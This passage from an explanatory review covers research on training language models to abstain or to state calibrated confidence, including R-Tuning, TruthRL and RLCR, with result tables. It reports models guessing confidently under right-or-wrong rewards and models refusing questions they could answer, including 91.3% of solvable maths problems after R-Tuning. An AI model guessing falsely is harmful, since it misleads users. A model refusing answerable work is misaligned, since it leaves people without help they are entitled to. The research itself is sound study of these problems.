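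Some school exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like these and told students about them. Stating the penalty in the question also lets a single model adjust how readily it answers and do well at any penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer scores better than one that usually guesses when the penalty is high, but worse when it is low. Testers can check whether a model adjusts by comparing its right and wrong answers at different confidence targets, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration.

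The paper makes an argument about incentives and surveys benchmarks, but it doesn't test whether new grading rules change a model. A leaderboard doesn't train models, but developers often use the same grading rule in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that reinforcement learning for reasoning models normally gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so an abstention gets the same reward as an error.

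A model will also probably not follow a stated target without training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a search can fail, and the model then scores higher by guessing than by reporting the failure.

Kalai and colleagues concede that their three categories are crude. A biography with one error counts the same as one with ten, and the categories leave out hedged answers and requests for clarification. They also accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in real use, which differs between users and tasks, but they settle for stated targets that may be somewhat arbitrary.

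### Teaching refusal by demonstration

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) dealt with the SFT obstacle by sorting the training questions according to whether the pretrained model answered them correctly. They had the model answer each question once and compared its answer with the correct one. In the main version, the demonstration keeps the correct answer and adds "I am sure" if the model answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it did not. In a second version, a phrase such as "The answer is unknown" replaces the correct answer in the demonstration for each question the model got wrong.

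The second version shows the downside of refusal most directly. The table gives results for LLaMA-13B, an early open model, as percentages of all questions, calculated from its accuracy and how often it answered. ParaRel contains questions about short facts, such as a person's citizenship. Each test has one part on subjects that appeared in training and another on new subjects.

| Test | Ordinary SFT: right | Ordinary SFT: wrong | R-Tuning: right | R-Tuning: wrong | R-Tuning: declined |
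|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 66.5 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 5.7 | 56.0 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 41.8 | 58.2 | 23.0 | 7.2 | 69.8 |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 43.0 | 57.0 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 57.5 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 51.2 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 15.8 | 51.7 |

In the first row, R-Tuning prevented 28 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 28 right ones. This is no improvement with *c* = 1 but a large one with *c* = 4. In the other rows, it prevented roughly two to three wrong answers for each right one it lost.

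The first row looks bad partly because of how R-Tuning sorted the questions. The pretrained model answered only 41.5% of those ParaRel questions correctly, while the model trained with ordinary SFT answered 66.5%. The pretrained model could therefore have learned to answer many of the questions it failed, but R-Tuning taught it to decline them.

The R-Tuning model's tendency to refuse carried over to questions with no answer, such as one about the lifespan of the "Leogoteo", a creature that doesn't exist. It refused 99.9% of these, while the ordinary SFT model refused 2.4%, even though its instructions allowed it to.

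### Demonstrations against preferences

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on the same questions. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from the chat version of Llama 2 7B and counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. The SFT data paired each known question with one of the model's own correct answers and each unknown question with a fixed refusal.

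For the preference methods, they ran SFT on half of this data so that the model would sometimes refuse, then sampled answers to the other half to build preference pairs. They ranked correct answers above refusals on known questions, and refusals above wrong answers on unknown ones. These pairs do contain a threshold, because the researchers had chosen one to decide what counted as known. DPO alone sometimes left the model unable to reproduce the refusal sentence, so they added an SFT term to the loss.

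By this strict standard, 55.0% of the test questions were unknown. The last column of the table is the difference between that figure and the share of unknown questions that the model declined to answer.

| Method | Right answers | Unknown, declined | Unknown, attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | 37.4% | 29.6% | 25.4% |
| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 8.8% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 16.4% |
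| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 14.4% |
| Best of ten, chosen by a reward model | 38.4% | 40.6% | 14.4% |

In this experiment, SFT made the model too cautious. It answered 6.0% of all questions wrongly, but it refused another 19.2% whose answers it knew. The preference methods recovered many of those answers by making the model answer more often. The combined share of right answers and proper refusals rose from 74.8% with SFT to 77.9% with DPO and 79.0% with best of ten. However, the preference methods did not reduce guessing. After DPO, the model attempted nearly twice as many unknown questions as after SFT, and some of those extra attempts were presumably wrong.

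Whether that is an improvement depends on the questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, only 24.7% of the questions were known, so readiness to answer was less useful. SFT scored 69.9% there on the combined measure, ahead of best of ten at 68.0%, DPO at 66.5% and PPO at 65.2%.

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on data with refusals for the questions that a different model, Baichuan2, could not answer. Llama 2's error rate fell to 1.7%, the lowest of any SFT model they describe in detail. But it refused 89% of the questions, including 36% that it could answer, and answered only 9% correctly. The Baichuan2 data contained more refusals, and some were badly matched to what Llama 2 could answer. Both differences probably contributed to the high refusal rate.

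They also tried something close to Kalai and colleagues' stated targets, using demonstrations alone. They built data sets with different standards for what counts as known, and put a "confidence level" from 0 to 1 in front of each question to mark which standard applied. The model refused more readily at lower levels, so users could make it more cautious or bolder without retraining it. This model had the best combined score on Natural Questions, 72.3%.

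### Giving abstention its own reward

More recent work uses reinforcement learning with scores chosen by the developer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these scores, answering is better on average than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. They train the model with GRPO, which compares each reply's score with the scores of other replies sampled for the same question.

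If the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, the model learns nothing from a group of one "I don't know" and three wrong answers, because all four replies get −1. With the three-way reward, the abstention in that group has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. In a group with two correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is −0.30. The abstention's advantage is positive when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group and negative when the reverse is true.

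Wei and colleagues trained two chat models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows average results, in percent, when the models had to answer from memory.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen 2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
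| SFT with refusals (R-Tuning) | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Best-answer fine-tuning with refusals | 31.7 | 56.8 | 11.5 | 23.8 | 48.4 | 27.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The second row is direct evidence for Schulman's and Goldberg's prediction. After SFT on correct answers, Llama stopped abstaining and its wrong answers rose by 22 points. About 15 of those points came from questions it had previously declined to answer, and the other 7 came from a fall in right answers.

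In the fifth row, reinforcement learning with the wrong reward also eliminated abstention. That model learned from its own answers and was penalized for errors, but it still gave more wrong answers than before. Changing only the reward for abstaining cut Llama's wrong answers from 63.3% to 20.5%, but also lowered its right answers by 5.7 points. Qwen's right answers fell by 10 points. This supports Kalai and colleagues' claim about incentives, at least when the grading rule is also the training reward.

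The comparison with the two SFT methods that use refusals is less clear, because they differ from the three-way reward in method and also use a much lower threshold for answering. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and labeled the question "I don't know" only if none of them was correct. SFT therefore trained the model to answer a question that it had got right once in 256 attempts, whereas the three-way reward favors abstaining on it. As a result, the table can't show how well SFT would do with a threshold of 50%.

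Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining without changing the ranking of the three replies. They used Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula, and the figures for right answers are calculated by subtracting errors and refusals from the total.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
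| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more than twice as often in the last row as in the first, although the ranking of the three replies would have been the same in both. Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% reduced errors by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. The next increase reduced errors by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points.

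Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. However, they judge this by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which assumes *c* = 1. If each error took off three points, the model in the last row would score higher than the one in the middle row, at 3.1 against −1.6.

### Refusals in the wrong place

A model can also become cautious in subjects where it has no reason to be. Wei and colleagues tested Llama on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, which were not used in this training. Before training, Llama solved 83.0% of them. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% and solved only 2.4%. Wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 6.4%, so an evaluation that reported only those would have shown a large improvement.

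The model trained with the three-way reward declined to answer 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%. It seems to have learned a rule closer to the intended one, perhaps because the reward made needless refusals less likely during training. SFT doesn't correct needless refusals in this way, because the model never produces a refusal for a judge to reject. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the three-way reward model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the models trained with ordinary SFT or the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong.

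These results come from short questions with known answers and from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reward also depends on a grader that can identify correct answers, though Wei and colleagues found similar results with three different language models as graders.

### A probability instead of a refusal

A single reward for abstaining fixes a single threshold, yet a student revising for a quiz and a doctor checking a dose may want different ones. Damani and colleagues train a model to give an answer together with a numerical confidence *q*, so that the person using it can decide where to draw the line. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

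$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-\big(q-\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\big)^2$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². Since this rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

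Some penalties for inaccurate confidence would reward a model for giving answers it knows to be false. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that the model correctly gives a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

The Brier score is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets. Suppose a model takes many exams, with targets spread evenly from 0 to 1, and answers whenever *q* exceeds the target. At a target *t*, the penalty is *t* for a wrong answer and 1 − *t* for withholding a right one, which gives the same threshold as their rule. The average penalty over all the exams is exactly half the Brier penalty, so RLCR trains the model for every threshold at once.

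Damani and colleagues tested it on Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained the model on HotpotQA, whose questions come with several paragraphs of text, and removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six other tests, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
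|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR made the model's stated confidence almost perfectly calibrated and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other tests, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than before training, and the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

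RLCR doesn't make the model abstain, so its results aren't directly comparable with TruthRL's. When the model gives a wrong answer with 10% confidence, it hasn't presented that answer as fact. A developer could replace any answer below 80% confidence with "I don't know" without retraining the model.

Such a cutoff is only as reliable as the model's calibration. On unfamiliar tests, where the calibration error is 0.21, answers that the model rates at 80% could well be right only 60% of the time. Stating confidence as a number can also be awkward in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday, where a person would say that they didn't know.
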